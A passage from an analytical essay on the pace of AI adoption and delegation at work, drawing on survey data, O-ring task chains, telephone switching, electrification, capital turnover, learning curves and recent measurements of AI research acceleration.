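Another problem is the wording of the question behind the best-known series. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks whether they use it in any business function. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the old wording focused on production rather than simple tasks like drafting emails.

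Allen's figures imply that just under 10% of firms used AI in September 2025, up 3.9 percentage points from a year earlier. By the end of December the figure was 18%. Some of that increase may be real, but most of it presumably comes from the new wording, since the Census Bureau found that use then stayed between 17% and 20% until May 2026. An analyst can't correct the old figures by multiplying them all by a constant, because Allen found that the reported rate jumped by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing.

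A break like this would ruin a search for early-warning signs, because it raises variance and autocorrelation even if no firm has changed what it does. For example, if 26 fortnightly readings fluctuate at random, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point and no autocorrelation, an eight-point step halfway through the year multiplies their variance by 65 and raises their autocorrelation to 0.87. An analyst who knows about the new question can start again from November 2025, but would then have only about a year of data.

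### Steps that depend on one another

The rule for choosing between a worker and a machine treats each task as independent of the others. The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*, describes work in which one bad step ruins the result. If a job has ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the job succeeds about 60% of the time.

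*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI. In its model, AI can carry out several consecutive steps as a chain, and a person checks only the final output. Checking takes the same effort however long the chain is, but a longer chain is more likely to go wrong.

Suppose the clerk matches an invoice to its delivery note, works out the discount and enters the payment, and each step takes ten minutes by hand. Checking the AI's output also takes ten minutes. If the output is wrong, the AI starts again and the clerk checks again. If the AI gets each step right with probability *q*, the clerk spends an average of 10/*q*ⁿ minutes checking a chain of *n* steps.

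Handing over a single step never saves time, because 10/*q* is more than ten minutes unless the AI is perfect. Handing over all three saves time once 10/*q*³ falls below thirty minutes, which happens when *q* passes 69%. A chain of two steps would need 71%. So the AI can improve from 40% to 69% without taking over any of the work, then take over all three steps after a slight further improvement.

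Critical slowing down need not precede such a jump. Just before it, a clerk who tries the AI on one step spends 14.4 minutes on it instead of ten, and so still has a good reason to go back to doing it by hand, though a weaker one than at 40%, when the step took 25 minutes. The firm switches because another arrangement now takes less time, even though the old one is still stable against small experiments.

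Demirer and colleagues looked for these links between steps using data on what AI can do, what people use it for and the order in which tasks occur. The steps AI does form unbroken runs more often than they would by chance. AI is also more likely to do a similar step in workflows where it does the neighbouring steps. It does fewer steps in workflows where the steps suited to it are scattered than in those where the same share is clustered together.

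A language model supplied the order of tasks for some of this analysis, although the results also hold for business processes ordered by practitioners. A more serious weakness is that the data on use come from Anthropic's chat records, where Bick and colleagues think too many conversations are assigned to generic tasks. The evidence also covers only one point in time, so while it supports the claim that neighbouring steps go to AI together, it does not show any workflow switching suddenly.

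Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation* (2026), give another reason why adoption may be delayed and then jump. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, so a machine has to be better still to replace the worker on those tasks. Firms may therefore automate several tasks at once even if the machines improve smoothly. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), adds that two occupations with the same average exposure to AI can differ greatly in how that exposure is spread across their tasks.

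Dependence between tasks also delays the economic gains from delegation. If a job consists of ten one-hour tasks and AI does nine of them instantly, the job still takes an hour. Jones and Tonetti call such bottlenecks weak links. In their simulation of AI as a continuation of past automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In a second simulation, where the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes in about 2060, once machines take over the last weak links. In either case, output is a poor guide to how much work people have already handed over. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) warns that harm may arrive sooner than the gains, since an AI that excels only at software could already help someone attack the financial system.

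### Telephone switching

Automation of single tasks is much older than AI. In the early twentieth century, telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied how AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, mechanised this work. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889, and AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919. Dial service covered 32% of its system by 1930 and 60% by 1940, but the last manual exchange operated until 1978.

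The switches took over local calls, while operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by nearly half when dial service arrived, and the number of clerks and mechanics grew. Both effects in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model therefore occurred within one company a century ago.

AT&T was slow to automate switching partly because switching affected almost everything else it did. Operators timed calls and wrote the tickets that other staff used to prepare bills. Callers in large cities asked operators for exchanges by name, so AT&T had to add letters to the dial.

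Feigenbaum and Gross's model shows why a company in this position might do nothing for a long time. Suppose a call costs $1 before any savings, automating each of two linked tasks saves 10 cents, and using the same method for both, whether manual or automatic, saves 15 cents. A call then costs 85 cents with both tasks done by hand, 90 cents with one automated, and 65 cents with both automated. Because automating one task raises the cost, a company that looked only at the first step would keep doing both by hand.

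Feigenbaum and Gross think interdependence contributed to the first thirty years of the ninety-year delay, and attribute much of the rest to the size of local markets. A network of 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections, so manual switching became unmanageable in big cities long before it caused problems in small towns. By 1940, 98% of the fifty largest cities in their sample had at least some dial service, compared with 7% of those outside the largest 500.

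AI takes on many different tasks at once, whereas AT&T's move to dial service replaced only one. Dial service meant much the same in 1920 as in 1970, so a single measure, the share of telephones with dial service, could track its progress. But that share was a national average over thousands of places, and it changed gradually even though most of the smaller cities each switched completely on a single date.

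### Ten tasks in one average

Averaging can hide warning signs too. In the made-up example from the first section, the recovery rate λ fell from 0.10 to 0.02 per day and the variance rose from 5 to 25. Suppose an observer sees only the average of ten tasks, each of which starts with a variance of 5 and fluctuates independently.

The variance of this average is the sum of the ten variances divided by 100, so it starts at 50/100 = 0.5. If one task slows down as in the example, the sum becomes 9 × 5 + 25 = 70, and the variance of the average rises to 0.7.

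| Tasks that slow down | Variance of the average | Increase | Autocorrelation, daily data | Autocorrelation, fortnightly data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | – | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| One | 0.7 | 1.4-fold | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Three | 1.1 | 2.2-fold | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| All ten | 2.5 | fivefold | 0.98 | 0.76 |

If the variance of one task in ten rises fivefold, the variance of the average rises only 1.4-fold. Even with a year of daily readings, the variance can be estimated only to within about 25%, so a 40% rise from one year to the next could easily be chance. If all ten tasks slow together, the average shows the full fivefold rise.

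Shared shocks and shared slowing have different effects. If all ten tasks respond to the same daily news but only one recovers more slowly, the variance of their average rises by just 16%, because the other nine fluctuate together and account for most of the variance.

The evidence suggests that workers who use AI use it for several of their tasks, but not all. Bick and colleagues found that the task alone explains 11% of the variation in AI use, while the task and the worker together explain 44%. Some people use AI for more tasks than others do. Using it for one task also seems to encourage using it for others. They estimate that a 10-point rise in AI use across a worker's other tasks raises its use in a given task by 5 to 7 points.

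To separate this effect from personal enthusiasm, Bick and colleagues predicted each worker's AI use in the other tasks from how often other people used AI for those tasks. The method assumes that enthusiasts are no more likely than others to choose jobs with tasks suited to AI. Bick and colleagues control for broad occupation, but more detailed controls leave too little variation for a reliable estimate.

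Tasks therefore appear to move in clusters, made up of one worker's tasks or neighbouring steps in a workflow. Across the economy, tasks are at very different stages, with rates of AI use from zero to 61%. A national average would probably weaken a warning signal heavily, while a measure confined to one cluster might preserve most of it. But these surveys measure how much people use AI, not how quickly they return to old habits after a disturbance, so they cannot establish whether recovery rates fall together. Bick and colleagues' quarterly survey waves would also be too far apart to detect such a pattern.

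Research on multistage transitions, in which parts of a system tip at different times, helps in deciding what to monitor. In *Early Warnings for Multistage Transitions in Dynamics on Networks*, MacLaren, Kundu and Masuda (2023) simulated networks of about a hundred connected components, each of which could settle in a low or high state. As they strengthened the connections, groups of components jumped to the high state in stages. Autocorrelation and variance tended to rise before each stage. In one network, average autocorrelation dropped again after a large group had jumped, so a fall in a warning sign might mean only that one stage was over.

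Watching five well-chosen components usually gave a signal as good as or better than watching all of them, provided that the five had not yet tipped and had many connections, especially to components that had tipped. Five chosen at random were of little use. For delegation, the equivalent would be to watch tasks that people still do but that are connected to several that AI already does, such as approving a payment after AI has matched the invoice and calculated the discount.

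MacLaren and colleagues let their simulated systems settle before taking 250 readings at each strength of connection, and their signals deteriorated when they took fewer. No survey of AI use takes nearly that many readings. The simulated components also lose stability before they tip, whereas the clerk's three steps go to AI as soon as the chain becomes cheaper. An observer trying to anticipate that kind of switch would do better to track how reliable the AI is at each step and how long its work takes to check.

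## Spreading as software, with and without new equipment

Even if every car buyer switched to electric tomorrow, petrol cars would stay on the roads for years, because most people keep a car until it wears out. Capital turnover, the wearing out and replacement of equipment, limits how fast any stock of machines can change. It doesn't seem to limit delegation to AI. When the building firm subscribes to an AI system, the clerk can use it the same afternoon on their existing computer, and the firm doesn't have to scrap any equipment.

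### How fast a stock of machines can change

Let *F* be the new type's share of the machines in use, *s* its share of sales and *L* the average lifetime of a machine. Suppose that the total number of machines stays constant, and that every machine has the same chance, 1/*L*, of going to the scrapyard each year, whatever its age. Then

dF/dt = (s − F)/L

Each year a fraction 1/*L* of the stock leaves and the same number of machines arrives. A share *F* of those leaving are already of the new type, as are a share *s* of those arriving. If all sales switch at once, *s* is 1 and the solution is

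F = 1 − exp(−t/L)

| Average lifetime | Changed after 3 months | After 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 2% | 6% | 28% |
| 5 years | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 1 month | 95% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Fifteen years is a plausible life for a car, and one month is the usual term of a software subscription.

The assumption of constant scrappage is wrong for cars, since few owners scrap a two-year-old one. If every car lasted exactly fifteen years and their ages were evenly spread, a third of the stock would be replaced within five years and all of it within fifteen. Constant scrappage gives a similar 28% after five years but leaves 37% of the old cars on the road after fifteen, so the formula is fairly accurate for the early years but not for the later ones.

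For a subscription, the formula describes customers who reconsider every month or so and switch at the first opportunity. But even when switching is free, some people do it at once and others keep putting it off. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, a review of AI adoption by the research group Epoch AI, mentions that half of eligible iPhones moved to the next version of Apple's operating system within about five weeks. At a constant rate, 95% would have moved within five months, but only about 70% did.

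### Electric motors in steam-powered factories

Short lifetimes allow fast change but don't guarantee it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that a product can be available to everyone on its first day and still change little, because people need time to alter their routines and learn what can go wrong. Organisations adapt even more slowly. Firms rarely write down everything they know about their own work, so each may have to find its own way of using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the transformative effects to take decades.

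They expect the longest delays where mistakes can do serious harm. They had earlier compiled a list of about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting who will commit a crime or which child is at risk of maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. The health software company Epic built a more ambitious tool to predict sepsis, which did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had been relying partly on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

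Their main historical case is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. Power stations were running in New York and London by 1881, but according to an article on the History News Network, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove every machine through belts running at the same speed, and owners stacked the floors around it. Replacing only the engine with electric power brought little benefit.

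The gains from electrifying factories came when owners gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates this change to between 1880 and 1930. It saved energy, but Devine thinks the greater output from the same labour and capital mattered more. Firms also had to hire and train people differently, because workers in the new factories had more autonomy. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated markedly only after the First World War, roughly forty years after the first power stations.

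Some of those forty years may not be relevant to AI. Owners had to learn how to run an electric factory, but they also had to pay for one, and abandoning a sound building with a working steam engine was expensive. That part of the delay was ordinary capital turnover, and a firm that adopts AI for office work has no such building to replace. The delay from learning does apply to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly emphasise it, but they don't say how much of the forty years it accounts for.

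### Whether the boldest set the pace

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious users, but that the most aggressive users will set the speed of adoption. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool holds meetings, pays millions and sends its doctors on training courses, but a doctor can paste a treatment plan into ChatGPT and ask whether anything is missing without any of that. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It adds that people often use these systems against company policy because asking one for help is much like asking a colleague.

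The AI Futures Project also argues that a few users matter far more than the rest: AI companies, where AI can speed up research, and then governments and the military. It accepts that some organisations will resist adopting AI as long as they can, and that it faces more barriers in industry, especially where firms need robots or refitted factories.

The reply shows that people can bypass institutions, but the percentages are a poor measure of how far they do so. The 76% may include both doctors who asked for a second opinion once and doctors who ask about every patient. Bick and colleagues, whose survey the previous section described, found signs that some workers bypass institutions and that others are blocked by them. Among special education teachers, 71% use AI at work, about double the rate that its technical abilities would predict. Among medical secretaries, who handle sensitive records,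 the predicted rate was 61%, but the actual rate is 17%. Bick and colleagues suggest that workers with latitude over how they work often find their own uses for AI.

Similarly, nobody at the building firm needs to approve an email that the clerk wrote with a chatbot's help. But the clerk cannot let an AI system pay suppliers until someone connects it to the firm's bank account, and that person will probably ask questions. Bypassing institutions therefore speeds up the use of AI for help with tasks more than it speeds up the delegation of decisions that institutions control.

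### What the surveys show

The Real-Time Population Survey, the source of Bick and colleagues' figures on tasks, is the best test of the two positions. Bick, Blandin and Deming publish its results as separate series, including *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, *Adoption Rate for Work* and *Time Savings*. The figures for AI-assisted hours in 2024 and May 2026 come from FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, and the latest figures come from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*.

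| | 2024 (start of series) | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 44.6% | 61.8% | 60.8% |
| Workers who use it for work | 33.3% | 45.2% | 40.5% |
| Work hours assisted by it | 4.1% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Work hours saved by it | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.1% |

Many workers use generative AI, but for a small share of their working hours. In May 2026, 39.2% of workers had used it for work in the previous week. If these users worked average hours, it helped with about 16% of their working time, or a little over six hours in a forty-hour week, and saved them about two hours. The savings are based on workers' own guesses of how much longer the same work would have taken without AI.

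The share of workers using AI for work fell by 4.7 points in August, which is hard to interpret. With around 3,500 workers in each wave, chance alone would rarely move the share by more than about 2.5 points, or somewhat more once survey weighting is included. Harvard University gives no reason for the drop, and the share was still three points higher than a year earlier.

In late 2024, Delcid, Gao and Jeon (2024) reported that 39.4% of adults had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's launch, compared with about 20% for the internet after two years and for personal computers after three. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that use at work had grown only as fast as it had for the personal computer. It has since spread faster. According to Harvard University, AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that computers took, which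 implies that computers needed about ten years.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison ignores how much people use each technology and what it costs, since computers were expensive and chatbots are cheap or free. They write that AI may even have spread more slowly than the computer when measured by hours of use. No one in this exchange gives comparable hours for early computers, so this is untested. For August 2024 they cite a range of 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, from the first version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. Both 2026 readings are well above that range.

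Fitting an S-curve gives another way to compare speeds. Between August 2024 and May 2026, the share of workers using AI grew at a rate that corresponds to a *b* of 0.29 per year, compared with about 0.33 when cars replaced horses. AI needs no new equipment on the user's side, yet it spread slightly more slowly in that period than cars did a century ago. Using the August 2026 figure instead of the May one lowers *b* to about 0.15.

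But this slow curve can't describe how AI reached a third of workers. Extended backwards, it puts AI at 1% of workers in early 2011, more than eleven years before ChatGPT. The data look more like those for the iPhone updates, where people who were ready to switch did so quickly and the rest followed slowly. The AI Futures Project is right about the fast start, while the slow adoption afterwards looks more like what Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

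The tail may be more changeable than an operating system's, because people who have started using AI keep finding new uses for it. Bick and colleagues report that workers with at least six months' experience of AI use it for more of their tasks than workers with less experience do. They interpret this as learning, though people keen enough to start early might have used it for more tasks anyway.

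The AI Futures Project also objects that counting hours of use can understate AI's influence. An official could ask a chatbot how to set tariffs and have a national policy within one session, so a tiny share of hours could account for a large share of the influence. This is a fair point about importance, but it makes the claim of rapid diffusion harder to test, because no survey weights hours of use by their consequences.

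### Why firms are slower than their workers

Firms buy AI much faster than they reorganise around it. By September 2026, more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). That figure appears to come from customers of Ramp, a corporate card company, and Epoch AI warns that these customers may be early adopters. Allen reports a Census Bureau figure of 18% for businesses that had adopted AI by the end of 2025. In *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck (2026) reports executives' view that most companies have not worked out what to do after giving their workers access to AI.

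In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) writes that executives tell him a few teams of two or three people in almost every company have become ten to a hundred times more productive. The company as a whole has not, and the small teams cause infighting by doing work that belongs to other departments. Mollick blames AI products designed for one person working alone, which leave a firm of 10,000 people with 10,000 private accounts. Factory owners who bought an electric motor but kept the belts may have had a similar problem. The executives' accounts are anecdotal, though, and a tenfold gain for a few teams is consistent with the survey's 2% of hours saved across the workforce.

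The information sector may already be past this stage. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows the sector's productivity growing much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy overall. If AI is the cause, the lag was a few years instead of forty. The sector does most of its work on computers, so it had less to rebuild than most sectors.

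Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, now call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still hold that human and organisational change will set the pace, but they criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. For example, many people end the discussion once they have pointed out that new drugs must go through years of clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask whether society can make the trials faster.

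This makes organisational delay quite different from the lifetime of a car. A car wears out at roughly the same rate whatever its owner's competitors do, but a firm can keep a routine for decades or drop it during a quarter of poor results. In the formula for turnover, *L* could stand for the average time between redesigns of a firm's invoice process. If *L* is five years and every redesign hands the checking to AI, 18% of firms will have switched after a year. If competition shortens *L* to one year, 63% will have.

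Forecasters therefore lose one of their better tools, Mercure's method for estimating the pace of a substitution early. It depends on knowing how long machines last, and nobody has measured a comparable lifetime for office routines. Physical turnover also gave forecasters advance warning, because cars' share of production rose years before their share of vehicles in use. A monthly subscription gives little such warning, since it is in use within a few days of purchase.

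### The equipment AI does need

Someone must still buy chips, build data centres and find electricity to run AI. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) puts the AI spending of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at $180 billion in 2026, double the year before. The claim that AI spreads without capital turnover is therefore true only of some of its users.

People who use AI on a screen already have the equipment, because they or their employers bought computers and phones in an earlier substitution. AI has spread faster than the personal computer did partly because it runs on machines people already own. Physical work requires new equipment again. Bick and colleagues found no reported AI use in driving trucks or collecting specimens from patients. Handing such work to AI would mean buying vehicles or robots, and how long this equipment lasts and how fast factories can build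 it would limit the pace, much as they do for electric cars.

Suppliers, by contrast, face a limit on volume, because their chips can run only so many requests at once. But the same chips can run last year's model or this year's, so a supplier can switch models without replacing its chips. Epoch AI found that almost all paid use of Anthropic's models on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models, moved to the newest one within two months. Google's customers switched more slowly, and an older Gemini model remained the most used after several newer ones had come out.

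The limit on volume constrains how much each person uses AI more than how many people use it. OpenAI's chief executive said that the amount of text its systems handled grew fiftyfold between November 2023 and October 2024. The number of ChatGPT users grew about threefold at most, so Epoch AI estimates that volume per user may have risen by as much as twenty times. If the clerk switches from asking occasional questions to having an AI system read every invoice, the number of users stays the same but the demand for chips multiplies.

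Chips also wear out or become too costly to run, though their lifetime matters less while suppliers are expanding. If the stock of machines grows at a rate *g*, the formula becomes

F = 1 − exp(−(1/L + g)t)

Suppose that chips last five years on average. In a stock of constant size, 18% of the chips would be less than a year old. If the stock grows by half each year (*g* = 0.41), that share rises to 45%, and how fast chips are built matters more than how fast they wear out. If investment stopped, lifetimes would matter again, since 18% of capacity would disappear in the first year and a third within two years. A society that had delegated a great deal of work to AI would therefore need to keep buying chips just to keep that work delegated.

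There is some evidence that suppliers ration use. According to Epoch AI, in 2025 they strictly limited how often people could use the best models for free and capped requests per minute or per day. A shortage of chips would explain these limits, but so would a wish to sell subscriptions. Epoch AI lists computing capacity as a possible bottleneck but doesn't say that it has become one. If it did, users would notice higher prices, tighter limits or slower answers, and adoption could stall even though people were willing to delegate more.

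### When everyone has the same supplier

An AI supplier's customers can all lose the service in the same minute, and an update can change how it behaves for all of them overnight, whereas petrol cars break down at different times. The AI Futures Project recalls that after an untested update, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Everyone who used Grok that day got the same faulty version.

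Shared shocks of this kind can imitate a warning sign. Suppose that 1,000 building firms each track the share of invoices that clerks still check by hand. As in the original example, each share recovers at λ = 0.10 per day and has a variance of 5. If the shocks are unrelated, such as a clerk falling ill at one firm and a muddled delivery at another, they mostly cancel out, and the variance of the average is 5/1,000 = 0.005. Now suppose that the firms sign up with one AI supplier, so that a fraction ρ of the variance of the shocks is common to all of them. The variance of the average becomes

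(σ²/2λ) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/1,000)

| | Variance of the average | Increase | Autocorrelation, daily data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared shocks | 0.005 | – | 0.90 |
| No shared shocks, all firms slow to λ = 0.02 | 0.025 | fivefold | 0.98 |
| 1% of shock variance shared | 0.055 | 11-fold | 0.90 |
| 10% of shock variance shared | 0.50 | about 100-fold | 0.90 |

If only 1% of the shock variance is shared, the variance of the average rises more than it would if every firm's recovery slowed to a fifth of its former rate. An observer who relied on variance alone would raise a false alarm because the firms had chosen the same supplier. Autocorrelation stays at 0.90 because each firm still recovers as quickly as before, so checking both statistics would avoid the mistake here.

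Outages and updates are harder to deal with than the steady small shocks in this example. Suppose a single firm's AI system fails for a day about once every fifty days, and each failure raises the hand-checked share by sixteen points until the next morning. The variance doubles from 5 to 10, while the daily autocorrelation drops from 0.90 to about 0.45. If the firm's recovery were also slowing, the outages could hide the resulting rise in autocorrelation.

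An update has the opposite effect because it lasts. If a better version lowers the hand-checked share by six percentage points halfway through a year of daily readings, the variance rises from 5 to 14 and the autocorrelation from 0.90 to 0.97. Both increases look like critical slowing down, although the firm recovers from small disturbances exactly as fast as before. An analyst who knows the date of the update can correct for the step, but suppliers may change their systems without announcing it. Comparing customers of different suppliers would help, since one supplier's update should not affect the others' customers.

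A common supplier can also make firms switch together. In the clerk's chain of three steps, AI became worth using once it got each step right 69% of the time. An update that raises its accuracy from 65% to 75% would make it worth using on the same day for every firm with the same workflow. American cities changed to dial telephones one at a time, which kept the national adoption curve smooth. Firms with different checking costs would have different thresholds, so they would not all switch at once, but they would not have to wait for an engineer to install equipment.

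Shared shocks are useful to researchers because they disturb many people at a known moment, as the 2021 fuel shortage did to British car shoppers, and suppliers' logs could record the recovery hour by hour. An outage forces customers back to working by hand, so how quickly they return to AI afterwards indicates how firmly established its use has become. To find out how strongly people are still drawn to working by hand, researchers would need a disturbance that increases AI use, such as a free trial, and would measure how long the extra use took to fade. Researchers cannot measure these changes with the quarterly surveys, and the companies that hold the daily records decide who sees them.

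## Improvement while adoption is under way

AI is improving while people are still deciding whether to use it, as the car did. Ford's Model T sold for about $850 in 1908 and for under $300 by the mid-1920s, while horses were disappearing from American roads. Similarly, the shift from sail to steam was long delayed until steamships improved. Improvement during adoption is therefore normal. If AI differs, the difference is in what drives the improvement and how it reaches existing users.

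### Learning curves and improving incumbents

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described how the cost of an aircraft fell by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Many other products have followed the same pattern, which economists call a learning curve:

C = C₁n^(−α)

Here C₁ is the cost of the first unit, *n* is the number built so far and α sets the speed of learning. If α is 0.32, every doubling of *n* cuts the cost by 20%. A battery maker whose thousandth battery costs $10,000 would make its two-thousandth for $8,000 and its four-thousandth for $6,400. After ten doublings, at about a million batteries, a battery would cost about $1,070.

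While sales grow exponentially at rate *b*, the total built grows at the same rate, and the cost falls at the rate αb. When cars replaced horses, *b* was 0.33 per year, which gives a fall in cost of about 10% a year. Once sales level off, each doubling of the total takes longer. A manufacturer that has already built ten years' worth of its current output needs another ten years to double that total and cut the cost by another 20%.

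So adoption lowers the cost, and the lower cost brings more adoption. If buyers lose interest, this source of improvement slows down as well.

The old technology may also improve, and historians of technology often call this the sailing ship effect. The clippers that delayed the shift to steam are the usual example. Sailing ships improved while steam was spreading, but this does not prove that steam was the cause, because clipper owners also competed with one another for tea cargoes and for passengers to the California gold rush. The economist Sandro Mendonça (2013) argued that sail was already modernising before steam was a serious rival on ocean routes.

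Whatever its cause, improvement in the old technology slows a substitution, because the new technology has to outperform something that keeps getting better. In delegation, the old technology is a person, and the clearest way for a clerk to check invoices faster is to use AI for part of the work. A sailing ship fitted with a small steam engine was still recognisably a sailing ship, but when a clerk works faster by using AI, it is harder to say whether the old way of working has improved or the new one has.

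### Upgrades, new functions and successors

A Model T bought in 1915 stayed a 1915 car while newer ones improved, so capital turnover delayed improvements too. If new machines improve at a rate *m* per year and owners scrap a constant fraction 1/*L* of the stock each year, the average machine in use is

1/(1 + mL)

times as good as a new one. With improvement of 10% a year and an average lifetime of fifteen years, that is 40%, or about half if every machine lasts exactly fifteen years. If a supplier moves its customers to the latest AI model after an average of one month, it is 99%. Some cars now receive software updates too, but an update cannot install a better battery.

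A cheaper electric car matters mainly to people about to buy a car. When an AI model is upgraded in place, the improvement also changes the work of people who decided to delegate long ago and may not have thought about it since.

An AI system can also acquire new functions, whereas a car that gets cheaper keeps the same function. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes an example among the company's research staff. In January they used coding agents, AI systems that write and run software on their own, mostly for research and infrastructure code. By August they were also using them much more for technical help and for monitoring training runs. Several teams that had held office hours to help colleagues with failed experiments noticed falling attendance, and one stopped holding them. The agents had taken over some of the help that colleagues used to provide. High-level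 planning remained a minimal share of what the agents produced.

The largest potential difference is that AI helps to develop its successor. Physical technologies have done this to some extent, since engineers use machine tools to make better machine tools and computers to design better chips, but a car contributes little to the design of the next car. On a learning curve, improvement depends on how much customers buy. If AI does the research, improvement also depends on how capable AI already is, and a few companies could keep improving it even while most of society hesitated to adopt it.

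Customers would still matter, because research requires chips, which take money to buy. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate early in 2026. He notes that more revenue pays for more computing power, so the older feedback through sales continues alongside the newer one.

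### Why buyers wait, and why subscribers need not

In *On Technological Expectations* (1976), the economist Nathan Rosenberg argued that expecting rapid improvement can slow adoption. Someone who buys a durable machine today is committed to it, and a better one next year would make it obsolete, so waiting can be sensible even if today's machine would already pay for itself.

Suppose the building firm can buy an invoice-checking machine for $6,000 that lasts ten years and saves $1,000 a year. Next year's model will cost the same but save $1,500 a year. Over ten years, ignoring interest and resale value, buying now leaves the firm $4,000 better off. Waiting a year leaves it $7,500 better off, because nine years of larger savings come to $13,500. Buying this year's machine and replacing it next year would leave the firm only $2,500 better off.

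Now suppose the firm can rent the same service for $600 a year and cancel at any time. Subscribing now saves a net $400 in the first year and $900 in each of the next nine, a total of $8,500. Waiting a year saves $8,100, so the firm gains nothing by waiting, even though the improvement is as large as before.

Subscriptions weaken Rosenberg's argument for waiting but don't refute it, because a firm must also train staff and connect the system to its records. Waiting can still be the better choice if the firm would have to repeat that work for next year's version, but not if the work will carry over. Rapid improvement therefore delays delegation mostly where each new version forces people to reorganise their work, and much less where they can use the new version the same way as the old one.

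### How fast AI is improving

Several recent measurements bear on the pace of improvement, but each measures something different.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Staff from METR, an independent evaluator, spent eleven weeks there. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main figures. METR found that Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmark scores has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

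The index covers tasks with clear criteria for success, and its link to messier work is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace METR's reasoning about the cause.

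If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If better methods and more computing power each contributed half of the earlier pace, and only methods sped up, methods would have to advance three times as fast to double the total. Discovering better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much effective labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner, so AI's help must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by ten, close to the factor of twelve that Anthropic staff report informally.

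Cotra thinks AI improvement could compound very rapidly, since each better model would speed up work on the next. Her calculation also shows how much extra labour a given acceleration requires, so the outcome depends on whether AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty of making discoveries. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

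Outsiders would have had trouble seeing the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of public models alone are consistent with one jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when models that Anthropic had not released are included. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress in public models is also becoming harder to measure, because once models score close to full marks on a benchmark, further improvement barely changes the score.

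OpenAI's measurements are closer to delegation itself. A second report under the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), followed in November. It estimates how often agents complete the tasks that researchers give them without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) lists the results by how long a person would need:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
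|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

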